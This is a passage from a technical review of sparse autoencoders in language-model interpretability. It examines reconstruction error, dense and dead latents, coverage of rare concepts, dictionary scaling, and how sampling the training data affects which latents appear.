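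Real dictionaries had between 38 and 106 such latents per model, which Delisle and Tan call tiles. These made up about 1% of the working latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred in another run. On GPT-2's massive tokens, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1. To test whether broken cancellation causes the damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. In GPT-2, Qwen and two of the Pythia models, this reproduced between 88% and 100% of the damage.

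A further test added a penalty on activation size to the training objective. TopK limits how many latents are active but does not penalize large activations, and the leaning pair needs 5.8 times as much total activation as a single aligned latent. The penalty raised the share of GPT-2's top 50 latents that recur across runs from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. This supports the explanation, but the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one aligned latent. Most of the top 50 still leaned partly towards PC1, though the direction of their lean was now consistent across runs.

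In GPT-2 the problem comes mostly from the first token of each passage. Ranking latents by their effect on the remaining tokens raised sharing among the top 50 from 5.5% to 70%. The result also depends on how a latent is removed. When Delisle and Tan replaced a latent's nonzero activations with nonzero values it takes elsewhere, instead of with zero, 83% of the top 50 recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B.

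### What removing the component repairs

Delisle and Tan propose a fix they call a bypass. They subtract each activation's component along PC1, train the SAE on what remains, and add the exact PC1 component back before the later layers run. In the affected models, this raised sharing among the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an SAE that is already trained, leaving PC1-aligned latents out of the ranking works about as well, requires no retraining, and excludes at most 4% of the working latents.

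Dropping the PC1-aligned latents from the ranking also leaves more useful latents at the top. In one experiment, the researchers tried to switch the model's next word between "is" and "are" by picking five of the top 50 latents and copying in their activations from a sentence with a different subject. With the original ranking, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they dropped the PC1-aligned latents, it worked 9%, 32% and 4% of the time, respectively.

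The bypass does much less for coverage. In Qwen, it cut the error outside PC1 by a third, from 33.0% to 21.8%, and reduced the rise in the model's loss by 44%. In the other models, the error fell by only 1% to 5% in relative terms. GPT-2's dictionaries, for example, still missed 13.7% of the content, compared with 14.1% before. Agreement between whole dictionaries also changed little, with 44% to 68% of all working latents recurring in another run. A good reconstruction does not rule out such disagreement. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes training runs with limited compute in which the reconstruction appears to have converged while the dictionaries from different seeds are barely more alike than random ones.

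### The unexplained remainder

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error of their GPT-4 dictionaries, measured as an FVU on activations scaled to equal length. The formula fitted substantially better when it included a term that does not shrink as the dictionary grows. With 64 active latents and a dictionary of 16 million, it gives an FVU of about 0.26, of which 0.19 is the fixed term. If the formula held at every size, even an infinitely large dictionary would miss 19% of the variance at that level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain other kinds of structure, or noise, that a sparse dictionary cannot learn efficiently.

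Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. ("Dark matter" also refers to rare features that no dictionary has learned, which are a separate topic.) They used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations from a public text collection. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. This probably also kept massive activations from distorting the results, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, where PC1's share of the variance falls from 97% to 3% when the first token is excluded.

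They fit the best linear map from the activation x to the SAE's error x − x̂, then tested it on held-out activations. If a dictionary lacks a latent for French text, its error on a French passage will contain the missing French direction. The strength of that direction is roughly a linear function of x, so a linear map can predict this part of the error. It could also predict pure noise in the activations, since that noise is part of x, but not error that depends on x nonlinearly.

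The map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error, depending on the dictionary, and typically about half. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with between 70% and 95% of its variance explained. The map seems to do more than correct for shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs to make their reconstructions too short. If it corrected only for shrinkage, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as x, but the similarity between them was only about 0.5.

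This divides the remainder into a linear part, which the map predicts, and a nonlinear part, which it doesn't. At the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, with the number of active latents held fixed. Engels and colleagues infer that the features the dictionary hasn't yet learned are mainly in the linear part. They also extrapolate that some linear error would remain at any dictionary size, so not all of the linear part consists of features that a larger dictionary would learn. At the other layers they examined, the nonlinear part shrank somewhat as dictionaries grew.

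The same division helps explain why larger SAEs fail on the same text as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues multiplied a smaller dictionary's squared error on each token by a single constant and used the result to predict a larger dictionary's error. The predictions were good, although they got worse as the difference in size grew. If a small dictionary reconstructs a passage badly, a larger one probably will too. When they plotted a sample of individual tokens, the linear error fell as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed mostly constant, so tokens with a lot of nonlinear error remain hard to reconstruct at every size. Gaps in coverage therefore do not average out over a text, and training a larger dictionary is an unreliable way to fill them.

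A weak encoder is one possible cause of the nonlinear error, since it can miss a feature that the dictionary contains, as in the example with the three colours. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the dictionary and replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of latents. Total FVU fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so most of it must have another source.

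It is less clear how much the linear and nonlinear parts of the SAE error differ in kind. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, and one trained on the linear part left 54%. The latents from the linear part were about five percentage points easier to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small and come from a single dictionary. Adding either part back to the reconstruction restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size, so both contain information that the model uses.

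### Errors that matter more than their size suggests

FVU depends on the length of an error but not its direction. As Engels and colleagues recount, Gurnee tested in 2024 whether direction matters by replacing activations either with SAE reconstructions or with random points at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions raised the model's loss more than the random points did. Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological because they seemed to lie in directions to which the model was unusually sensitive.

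Later work in 2024 by Heimersheim and Mendel, and by Lee and Heimersheim, changed the comparison by moving activations along the difference between two real activations instead of in a completely random direction, and the excess damage disappeared. A plausible explanation is that real activations hardly vary along most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the model does not need to respond to changes in those directions, while the difference between two real activations involves something the model does distinguish.

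On this reading, SAE errors are not especially destructive, so they are not evidence that something in SAE training goes badly wrong. The result is still discouraging for coverage. If the unexplained remainder were mostly noise that the model ignores, replacing x with x̂ should do less damage than a realistic change of the same size, but there is no sign of this in these comparisons.

### Dense latents

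Some latents that contribute to a good FVU are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and sometimes on half of them, whereas SAEs are meant to find sparse, specific features. Researchers usually struggle to tell what these dense latents respond to, and some have added penalties to the training objective to get rid of them. Removing dense latents reduces coverage if they represent something in the model, but not if they are artefacts of training.

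Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training produces dense latents regardless of the data. Using activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the subspace spanned by one SAE's dense latents and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect. This suggests that dense latents depend on the data and are not just a product of training.

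Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, so that together they can represent a quantity that varies both ways along a line. Sun and colleagues identified what several groups of them do:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or passage.
- Some, in the last layer, raise or lower the probability of every next token that begins with a particular letter.
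- One pair is closely related to how uncertain the model is about the next token, and removing it changes that uncertainty.
- One pair points mostly along PC1.

Another group of latents, in the middle layers, seems to stand for different things in different texts. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened one latent of each pair while the model was writing, and had another language model judge whether the result resembled the text on which that latent had been active. The judge rated at most about 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same passage, but between 53% and 80% when they came from other passages. A label based on examples from many texts would miss what these latents do.

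This is good evidence that dense signals exist in the model, but weaker evidence that each dense latent is one of the model's features. The tiles in GPT-2, for example, also arise from something real in the activations, and a new SAE trained without PC1 has no tiles, yet the direction of each tile is arbitrary. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that dense latents may similarly cover the right part of the space together without lining up with the model's own directions. They explained fewer than half of the dense latents, almost all of them in one model.

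### Older models and newer dictionaries

Most of these measurements come from models released between 2019 (GPT-2) and 2024 (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5). Delisle and Tan also scored published collections to see whether the dominance factor affects dictionaries that other researchers use. These included two for more recent models, Gemma Scope 2 (tested on Gemma 3 1B) and Qwen Scope (tested on Qwen3 8B). The table gives one dictionary from each of four collections, all from layers near the middle of the model.

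| Collection and model | Latents | Active per token | FVU | FVU outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 58 | 17.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama Scope, Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% | 32.5% |
| Gemma Scope 2, Gemma 3 1B | 16,384 | 61 | 12.4% | 27.4% |
| Qwen Scope, Qwen3 8B, all tokens | 65,536 | 50 | 22.5% | 2,077% |
| Qwen Scope, Qwen3 8B, extreme tokens removed | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% | 33.7% |

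The Gemma Scope 2 dictionary has a clearly lower total FVU than the Gemma Scope dictionary, but their FVUs outside PC1 are almost equal. This comparison is loose because the models and dictionary sizes differ. Across the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries tested, the median FVU outside PC1 was 2.1 times the total FVU. For most of the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope dictionaries, the two values were nearly the same.

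Two papers could correctly report very different scores for the same dictionary if they prepared the activations differently. Gao and colleagues scale every activation to the same length before encoding it, which prevents a few huge vectors from dominating. For one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside PC1 was 1.03 times the total FVU when both were measured on the scaled activations, and 10.9 times the total when both were measured on the original ones.

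Qwen Scope left activations of extreme size out of its training data. On ordinary tokens, its dictionaries behave normally and miss about a third of the variance. On all tokens, the error outside PC1 is about 21 times the variance there, and almost all of that error comes from the 0.8% of tokens that the filter removes. At an earlier layer, even the total FVU exceeds 1, so predicting the average activation for every token would do better. The dictionaries therefore do not usefully cover the extreme tokens, and a score computed on filtered text does not show this.

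## Rare concepts and the size of the dictionary

Variance explained and loss recovered are averages over tokens, so rare concepts barely affect them. Suppose a concept appears on one token in a million, and its contribution to the activation there is as large as the layer's average variance. Missing the concept completely would lower a dictionary's variance explained by only about a millionth of the total. To find out whether a dictionary covers rare concepts, researchers have to test for specific ones.

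### The completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that represented particular concepts in their three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short phrase ending in the concept's name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and noted the five latents with the largest activations on the final token. They then asked Sonnet to describe what each of these latents responds to. A human rater judged whether any description identified the concept, or some subset of it, as the most important part of what the latent responds to. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Richard Feynman did not count, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did.

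Larger dictionaries had latents for more of the concepts. The largest had latents for only 60% of London's boroughs, although Sonnet could even name dozens of streets in many of the boroughs.

Templeton and colleagues tested how coverage depends on frequency, using between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose single words that had few other meanings and ranged from very common to very rare. They estimated each word's frequency by counting how often it appeared with a space on either side in text similar to the SAE's training data. This method counts the verb "lead" as the metal and misses any name followed by a comma.

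The test can also both undercount and overcount concepts. It misses a dedicated latent that has only the sixth-largest activation, or one that Sonnet describes badly, and it gives full credit to a latent that covers only part of a concept. It does limit chance matches, which affect other concept counts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches latents to labelled attributes in images, and finds that even untrained SAEs score better as they grow from 128 to 4,096 latents, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a chance match. Templeton and colleagues considered only five latents per concept at every size, and chose them by activation rather than by how well they fit the label.

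### One over the number of live latents

Elements that the text mentioned often almost always had a latent, while elements it mentioned rarely or not at all did not have one. For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues looked for the frequency at which a concept has a 50% chance of having its own latent. This frequency was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, and it was similar in all four categories. The change around this threshold is gradual. When they multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly overlapped in a single S shape.

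| Latents in the dictionary | Dead | Live | Even chance slightly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones, so its threshold is only about 11 times lower. *ELROND* (2026), which applies SAEs to gradients from an image generator, reports a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. With 50,000 gradients for the single concept "monster", a dictionary of 2,048 latents used 1,497 of them (73%), and one of 65,536 used 9,228 (14%).

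A better training recipe might keep more latents alive, as one did for Gao and colleagues on GPT-4. We don't know whether the extra live latents would represent rarer concepts, although the rule suggests they would.

Some of the 65% may be working latents for very rare concepts. A latent with an independent one-in-12-million chance of activating on each token has about a 43% chance of never activating in the sample that Templeton and colleagues used. But latents often activate on related text as well as on the concept's name, which makes a working latent less likely to be missed.

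Under the rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to have an even chance of containing one dedicated to a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is about 83 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If 65% of latents still died, the full dictionary would need almost 3 billion. A smaller dictionary might still carry the information in a combination of latents, as in the New York City example.

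### How much text a rare latent needs

An SAE probably has to encounter a feature many times before it learns a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues reason that if the required number is the same for every feature, training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 83 times as much text. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so it would rise by a factor of about 7,000. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training the model did.

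Researchers have not generally increased the data this quickly. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gemma Scope used 4 billion tokens to train dictionaries of about 16,400 latents and 16 billion for those with a million, so the number of tokens per latent fell from about 244,000 to 16,000. Templeton and colleagues found that the most compute-efficient way to reduce the training loss was to increase the number of latents slightly faster than the number of steps. But rare concepts contribute little to that loss, so this approach may not be the best way to find them.

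A more direct measurement comes from Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained dictionaries on Llama 3.1 8B with a fixed number of training examples, but varied how many of these were unique activations and how many were repeats. If a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, the chance that U independent samples do not include it is

(1 − p)^U

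Repeating the samples cannot add a feature that none of them contains. For a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a set of 160 million activations has about an 85% chance of missing it. This estimate assumes that occurrences are independent, but a rare name often appears several times in one document and nowhere else, so the true chance is probably higher.

In their longest runs, with 1.28 billion training examples, Koriagin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of unique activations that brought variance explained within half a percentage point of the best result. A dictionary of 16,000 latents needed 20 million unique activations, and this number doubled each time the dictionary size doubled, reaching 160 million at 128,000 latents. That is about 1,200 unique activations per latent at every size, which supports the assumption that data must grow in proportion to the dictionary.

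At the same ratio, a billion latents would need about 1.2 trillion unique activations. Each Llama activation takes up 8 kilobytes, so storing them all would require about 10 petabytes. This estimate extrapolates from a single training run at each setting to a dictionary almost 8,000 times larger than any that Koriagin and colleagues tested. It may also be too low for rare concepts, because variance explained can level off while the SAE still has too few examples for its rarest latents.

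### Frequency in whose data?

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to Sonnet's training text, so a word that was rare in one was also rare in the other. This leaves two explanations for the threshold. The SAE may have had too few examples of a word to learn a latent for it, or Sonnet may have had too few to form a distinct feature.

The three dictionaries help separate these explanations because they all describe the same layer of the same model. If the largest has a latent for a rare element and the smallest does not, something missing from Sonnet can't explain the gap in the smallest. But this comparison does not explain why the largest dictionary misses some concepts.

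"Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations" reports that, for a collection of bird photographs, an SAE had no dedicated latent for purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved for that attribute showed them. The paper attributes this to there being too few photographs of purple underparts for the SAE to learn from. That would make the SAE's data the limiting factor, but one failed attribute is weak evidence.

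A better test would keep the model fixed and change how often chosen words appear in the SAE's training text. If making a word ten times more common gave it a latent, the SAE had previously had too few examples of it. If the word still had no latent, it would be more likely that the model has no separate direction for it at that layer. Training an SAE on a narrow domain similarly changes word frequencies, but many at once.

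### From knowledge to missing features

In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah used Claude's knowledge to argue that its dictionaries were far from complete. His examples included San Francisco's coffee shops and himself. Claude could identify him, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. He suggested that most of a model's features might be too rare for dictionary learning to find, and called these "dark matter", after the matter astronomers can't observe directly.

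For a single coffee shop, the argument runs as follows:

1. Claude can answer questions about the coffee shop.
2. To answer them, it must represent the coffee shop in its activations.
3. If it represents the coffee shop, it has a feature for it.
4. The dictionary has no latent for the coffee shop.
5. Therefore the dictionary lacks one of Claude's features.

The first premise is easy to check, as long as the question does not reveal the answer. Some form of the second is hard to avoid, because the model's weights affect its output only through its activations. But the second premise doesn't establish where the representation is. The dictionary covers one layer, and by that layer the model might already have retrieved the shop's street and no longer need to represent the shop, or the representation might not be complete until a later layer. Templeton and colleagues believe that many features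 are spread across several layers, and say that a dictionary for one layer can't properly describe a feature that later layers help to represent.

The third premise is the weakest, because Claude might identify the shop by combining more general features. A total of 400 features can represent four attributes with 100 possible values each, which is enough to distinguish 100 million places.

However, combinations do not easily explain arbitrary facts. A shop's neighbourhood and the type of food it sells do not determine its owner's name. To produce the name, some part of the model has to respond differently to this shop than to any other, even if that part's input represents the shop as a combination. That response might be spread over many neurons, or occur in a different layer from the one the dictionary covers. Arbitrary facts therefore make it more likely that the model has something specific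 to the shop, but not that the middle layer has a direction for the shop that the dictionary missed.

Larger dictionaries have latents for rarer concepts, but we could see this frequency threshold even if the model had no separate feature for any of these concepts, so it is weaker evidence for the third premise than it may seem. An SAE can also reduce its loss by giving a latent to a combination of features. Suppose the model represents a concept with two perpendicular features, each at strength 1. Using a separate latent for each adds 2λ to the loss, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, and adds only 1.41λ. The loss is lower every time the combination occurs, so an SAE with a limited number of latents should cover the most common combinations first.

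Reconstruction errors might distinguish the two possibilities. If the model has a direction for a coffee shop that the dictionary lacks, the errors in many different sentences about that shop should share a component that is absent from the errors for similar shops nearby. If the dictionary already covers the shop as a combination of entries, a classifier should recognise it about as well from the reconstructed activations as from the originals.

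Olah also suggests that models may have "memorization features", which could be extremely numerous and very rarely active. He notes that rare features are less important because they are uncommon. They do have less effect on the average loss, but a rare feature can still matter a great deal when the model uses it. He leaves open whether a much more efficient form of dictionary learning could find such features.

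### When added latents go to common structure

The extra latents in a larger dictionary can split a concept that a smaller one already covers, rather than represent rarer concepts. Of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. The two larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no apparent counterpart in the smallest. These resemble the novel latents that Leask and colleagues found by stitching.

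How an SAE should divide its latents between common and rare features is the subject of a theory by Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. They rank the model's features from most to least common and assume that feature i is present on a fraction pᵢ of tokens, where

pᵢ ∝ i^(−(1 + α))

A larger α means frequency falls more steeply with rank. If each feature needed exactly one latent, the best dictionary of N latents would cover the N most common features. But if a feature is a manifold, many latents can tile it. Michaud and colleagues assume that with nᵢ latents, the loss on such a feature is proportional to nᵢ^(−β). When β is small, each extra latent reduces the loss only a little, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added.

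The SAE minimises the total of pᵢ · nᵢ^(−β) over all features, using N latents in all. At the optimum, it can't gain by moving a latent from one feature to another, so pᵢ · nᵢ^(−(1 + β)) must be equal for all of them. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), where γ = (1 + α) ÷ (1 + β)

The rarest feature that the dictionary covers is roughly the one whose share falls to a single latent. Let D be the number of features covered. If α is smaller than β, D grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows more slowly:

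D ∝ N^((1 + β) ÷ (1 + α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary 100 times larger covers only about 25 times as many features. As the dictionary grows, the number of features covered per latent approaches zero. One manifold is enough to cause this. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed one latent. With β much smaller than α, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered only 3 million features, because about 97 million latents went to the manifold.

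The theory assumes that features occupy perpendicular directions and that no latent responds to more than one feature. Neither assumption holds exactly in practice. The theory's implications also depend on two exponents whose values are unknown.

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial shapes. On six- to eight-dimensional spheres whose points were all the same distance from the centre, β was about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. When the distance varied between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature varied in strength, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the best argument that manifolds do not cause the problem in real dictionaries. But the dilution that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama suggests that the artificial shapes may be too simple.

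To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope dictionaries by how often they activate. On logarithmic axes, the frequencies fell with slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they take to imply an α between 0.5 and 0.7. This appears to be a mistake, because the slope in their formula is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative, which the theory does not allow. Taken at face value, such a slow decline suggests that α is smaller than β and that dictionaries keep gaining new features as they grow. However, latent frequencies are a poor guide to feature frequencies, because splitting a common feature among many latents changes the ranking. Michaud and colleagues also estimate α from how quickly language models improve with size, which gives a value between 0.07 and 0.34, but they call this estimate highly speculative.

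The completeness test doesn't show which exponent is smaller. The same equations give a frequency for the rarest feature covered that is proportional to N^(−(1 + α)) if α is smaller, and to N^(−(1 + β)) if β is smaller. Templeton and colleagues found that this threshold frequency was roughly proportional to N^(−1), where N is the number of live latents. The smaller exponent must therefore be close to zero, but it could be either one. If β is smaller, the dictionary covers fewer features, but the frequencies fall so steeply with rank that the threshold still drops at the expected rate.

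Researchers can also look for tiling by checking whether a dictionary contains many nearly parallel latents. In Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Michaud and colleagues did not find a large share of latents with extremely similar neighbours. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, those neighbours were dead. This is evidence against a huge accumulation of latents on a curve, but weaker evidence against one on a manifold with several dimensions, where thousands of latents can fit without being so close together.

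The penalty on activity also affects how extra latents are used. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tests this on networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a known limit on the number of meaningful features. As the dictionaries grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, the apparent number of features levelled off when the penalty was 0.1 or more. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept rising, because the SAE was splitting features into spurious pieces. An increase in live latents therefore does not by itself show that a dictionary covers more of the model.

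### Dictionaries for newer models

Open dictionaries for newer models cover more layers, but not necessarily rarer concepts. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection that Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025 for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes SAEs with about 16,000 or 256,000 latents for every layer. Four layers of each model also have SAEs with about a million latents, far fewer than the 34 million in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. If the threshold rule holds for Gemma 3 and nearly all latents in these larger SAEs are live, a concept has to appear about once in a million tokens to have an even chance of getting its own latent.

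McDougall and colleagues say it is an open problem to measure what an SAE misses compared with a wider one, and how much this matters in practice. The dictionaries are public, so anyone could run the completeness test on them at several sizes and layers. But the dictionaries would not remove the uncertainty about whose data determines the threshold, because they were trained on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text.

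## Which inputs are sampled

Researchers can learn what a unit or latent responds to only by running inputs that activate it. If it stays at zero throughout a sample, it may do nothing, or the sample may lack whatever it responds to. How much researchers can conclude from this depends on the size of the sample and where the text came from.

### How much silence proves

Suppose a latent activates on a fraction p of tokens, and a researcher draws n tokens independently. The chance that the latent is silent on all of them is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. We can find the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

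e^(−pn) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a latent never activates on n independent tokens, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/n.

Templeton and colleagues tested for dead latents on 10 million tokens. A latent that is silent on all of them probably activates on fewer than one token in 3.3 million, but it may not be dead. A latent that activates on average once in 100 million tokens has about a 90% chance (e^(−0.1)) of staying silent throughout this test. Showing with 95% confidence that a latent's rate is below one in 100 million would take 300 million silent tokens.

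The bound applies to one latent at a time. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) uses a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4o and also counts a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activation. If every latent activated on one token in 3.3 million, about 5%, or 105,000, would still not activate in a sample of that size. The training recipe, from Gao and colleagues, gives latents that count as dead an extra signal to rebuild what the other latents miss. That signal could push a working latent that responds to something very rare towards a different role.

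Real samples consist of passages or whole documents, so their tokens are not independent. Suppose a sample of 10 million tokens contains 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a latent responds to a surname that appears 20 times in one of every 20,000 documents. The latent then responds to one token in a million. Ten million independently drawn tokens would almost certainly include the surname, but there is about a 61% chance that none of the 10,000 documents contains it.

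If a latent activates m times in each document where it activates at all, finding no activations in n tokens only shows that its rate is below about 3m/n. For the surname, that limit is 60 tokens in 10 million instead of three. Researchers can't measure m for a latent they have never seen activate, so counting documents is safer than counting tokens.

### Neurons that never fire

Researchers found silent units in language models before SAEs became common. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded neurons in OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's neurons use the ReLU, which makes it clear whether one is active. The sample contained over 20 million tokens from sources including Wikipedia, Reddit, computer code, legal texts and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never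 activated on any of these tokens.

Voita and colleagues note that these neurons might be unable to activate, or might respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. The bound above implies that each neuron probably activates on fewer than one in 6.7 million tokens, though this limit is somewhat higher if its activations cluster in documents. All the silent neurons were in the first half of the network, and the layers with the most silent neurons were also those where the other neurons activated least often. Many of those other neurons were very specific. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons each responded to only a few tokens, such as the different forms of the word "weather". Some of the silent neurons may therefore be even more specialised, though others could still be useless.

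Voita and colleagues also found neurons that activated only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. Such a neuron would look dead in the sample used by Engels and colleagues, who dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage. They had good reasons for dropping them, but any filter on the inputs can hide units that respond to what it removes.

### How much data, and which activations

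The choice of inputs also affects which latents exist. Koriagin and colleagues showed that larger dictionaries need more unique activations to reach their best variance explained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether a dictionary trained on less data contains the same latents as one trained on more.

They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3 8B, using web text and dictionaries of 16,384 or 65,536 latents. They compared four designs: standard ReLU, BatchTopK (which keeps the largest scores across a batch of tokens), JumpReLU (which keeps scores above a learned threshold), and Matryoshka BatchTopK (which trains nested groups of latents). The full budget was 500 million activations. For budgets of 5, 25 and 50 million, they ran the same kind of text through the model but kept only 1%, 5% or 10% of the activations.

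For the Gemma dictionaries with the ReLU or BatchTopK design, training on 5 million activations instead of 500 million lowered the share of loss recovered by less than one percentage point on average. However, this score uses the lenient zero baseline. One of the Qwen dictionaries recovered 98.4% of the loss with 5 million activations and 98.9% with 500 million, so the smaller sample left about 45% more loss unrecovered (1.6% instead of 1.1%).

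The latents themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent in a small-budget dictionary with one in the 500-million dictionary, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a match as strict only if both pairings gave the same partner and both similarities were above 0.7.

| Model | Design | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
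| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | BatchTopK | 1.1% | 8.8% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | ReLU | 18.6% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 1.7% | 8.4% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 23.5% | 29.1% | 32.2% |

Without the similarity requirement, the two pairings agreed for 67% of the Gemma BatchTopK latents at 5 million activations. This looser agreement means little, since one such pair in a ReLU dictionary consisted of a latent for medical topics, particularly cancer, and one for mathematical expressions and code.

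It is unclear how much of the change comes from the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each activation only once, in batches of 2,048. These statements conflict, because 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches, while 500 million fill about 244,000. If the runs with less data also had fewer training steps, some of their latents may not have finished training.

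The two runs may also have shared starting weights, which would make matches easier to get. In two of the three example pairs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which is very unlikely otherwise. Unless the count excludes them, latents in the ReLU dictionaries that died early in both runs could match because neither had moved far from its starting weights. We should not expect 100% of latents to match, since dictionaries trained on the same amount of data from different seeds also disagree.

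Ghosh and colleagues prove that training on a random subset leads to the same dictionary as training on the full data, as the amount of data approaches infinity. But the proof assumes that training succeeds and that only one dictionary, apart from the order of its latents, minimises the loss. The stitching experiments and the weekday circle are reasons to doubt the second assumption for real models.

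They also compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Common activations remain common in a random subset, whereas farthest-point sampling spreads the subset out and favours long vectors. At 5 million activations, farthest-point sampling raised the average vector length by 29% in Gemma and 34% in Qwen, while random sampling left it almost unchanged.

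Random sampling scored better on loss recovered, and usually did better in tests that removed a few latents to change one thing about the model without disturbing others. In 79% of comparisons, farthest-point sampling gave latents that were easier to describe, judged by whether a language model's description of a latent predicted its activity on new text.

These comparisons did not hold the number of active latents fixed. In one pair of Qwen dictionaries trained on 5 million activations, the one trained on randomly sampled activations used about 86 latents per token on the test text, and the other used about 63. Using fewer latents tends to make reconstruction worse and could make latents easier to describe, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the choice of activations. An activation that lies far from the others also may not be an example of a rare concept.

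### Dictionaries for one domain

If a concept is too rare in general text to get its own latent, a researcher can train on text where it is common. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) used a small set of examples from a domain to find similar text in a large general collection, then fine-tuned an existing SAE on that text. For physics, they used 9,200 tokens of examples to find 13.9 million tokens of web text, and fine-tuned an SAE with 16,384 latents for the first-generation Gemma 2B. On physics papers, this SAE preserved the model's predictions better than one fine-tuned on the whole web collection, at similar numbers of active latents. It also covered more of the papers' rare words, where a word counted as covered if it was among the ten tokens that some latent most strongly promoted as the model's next word.

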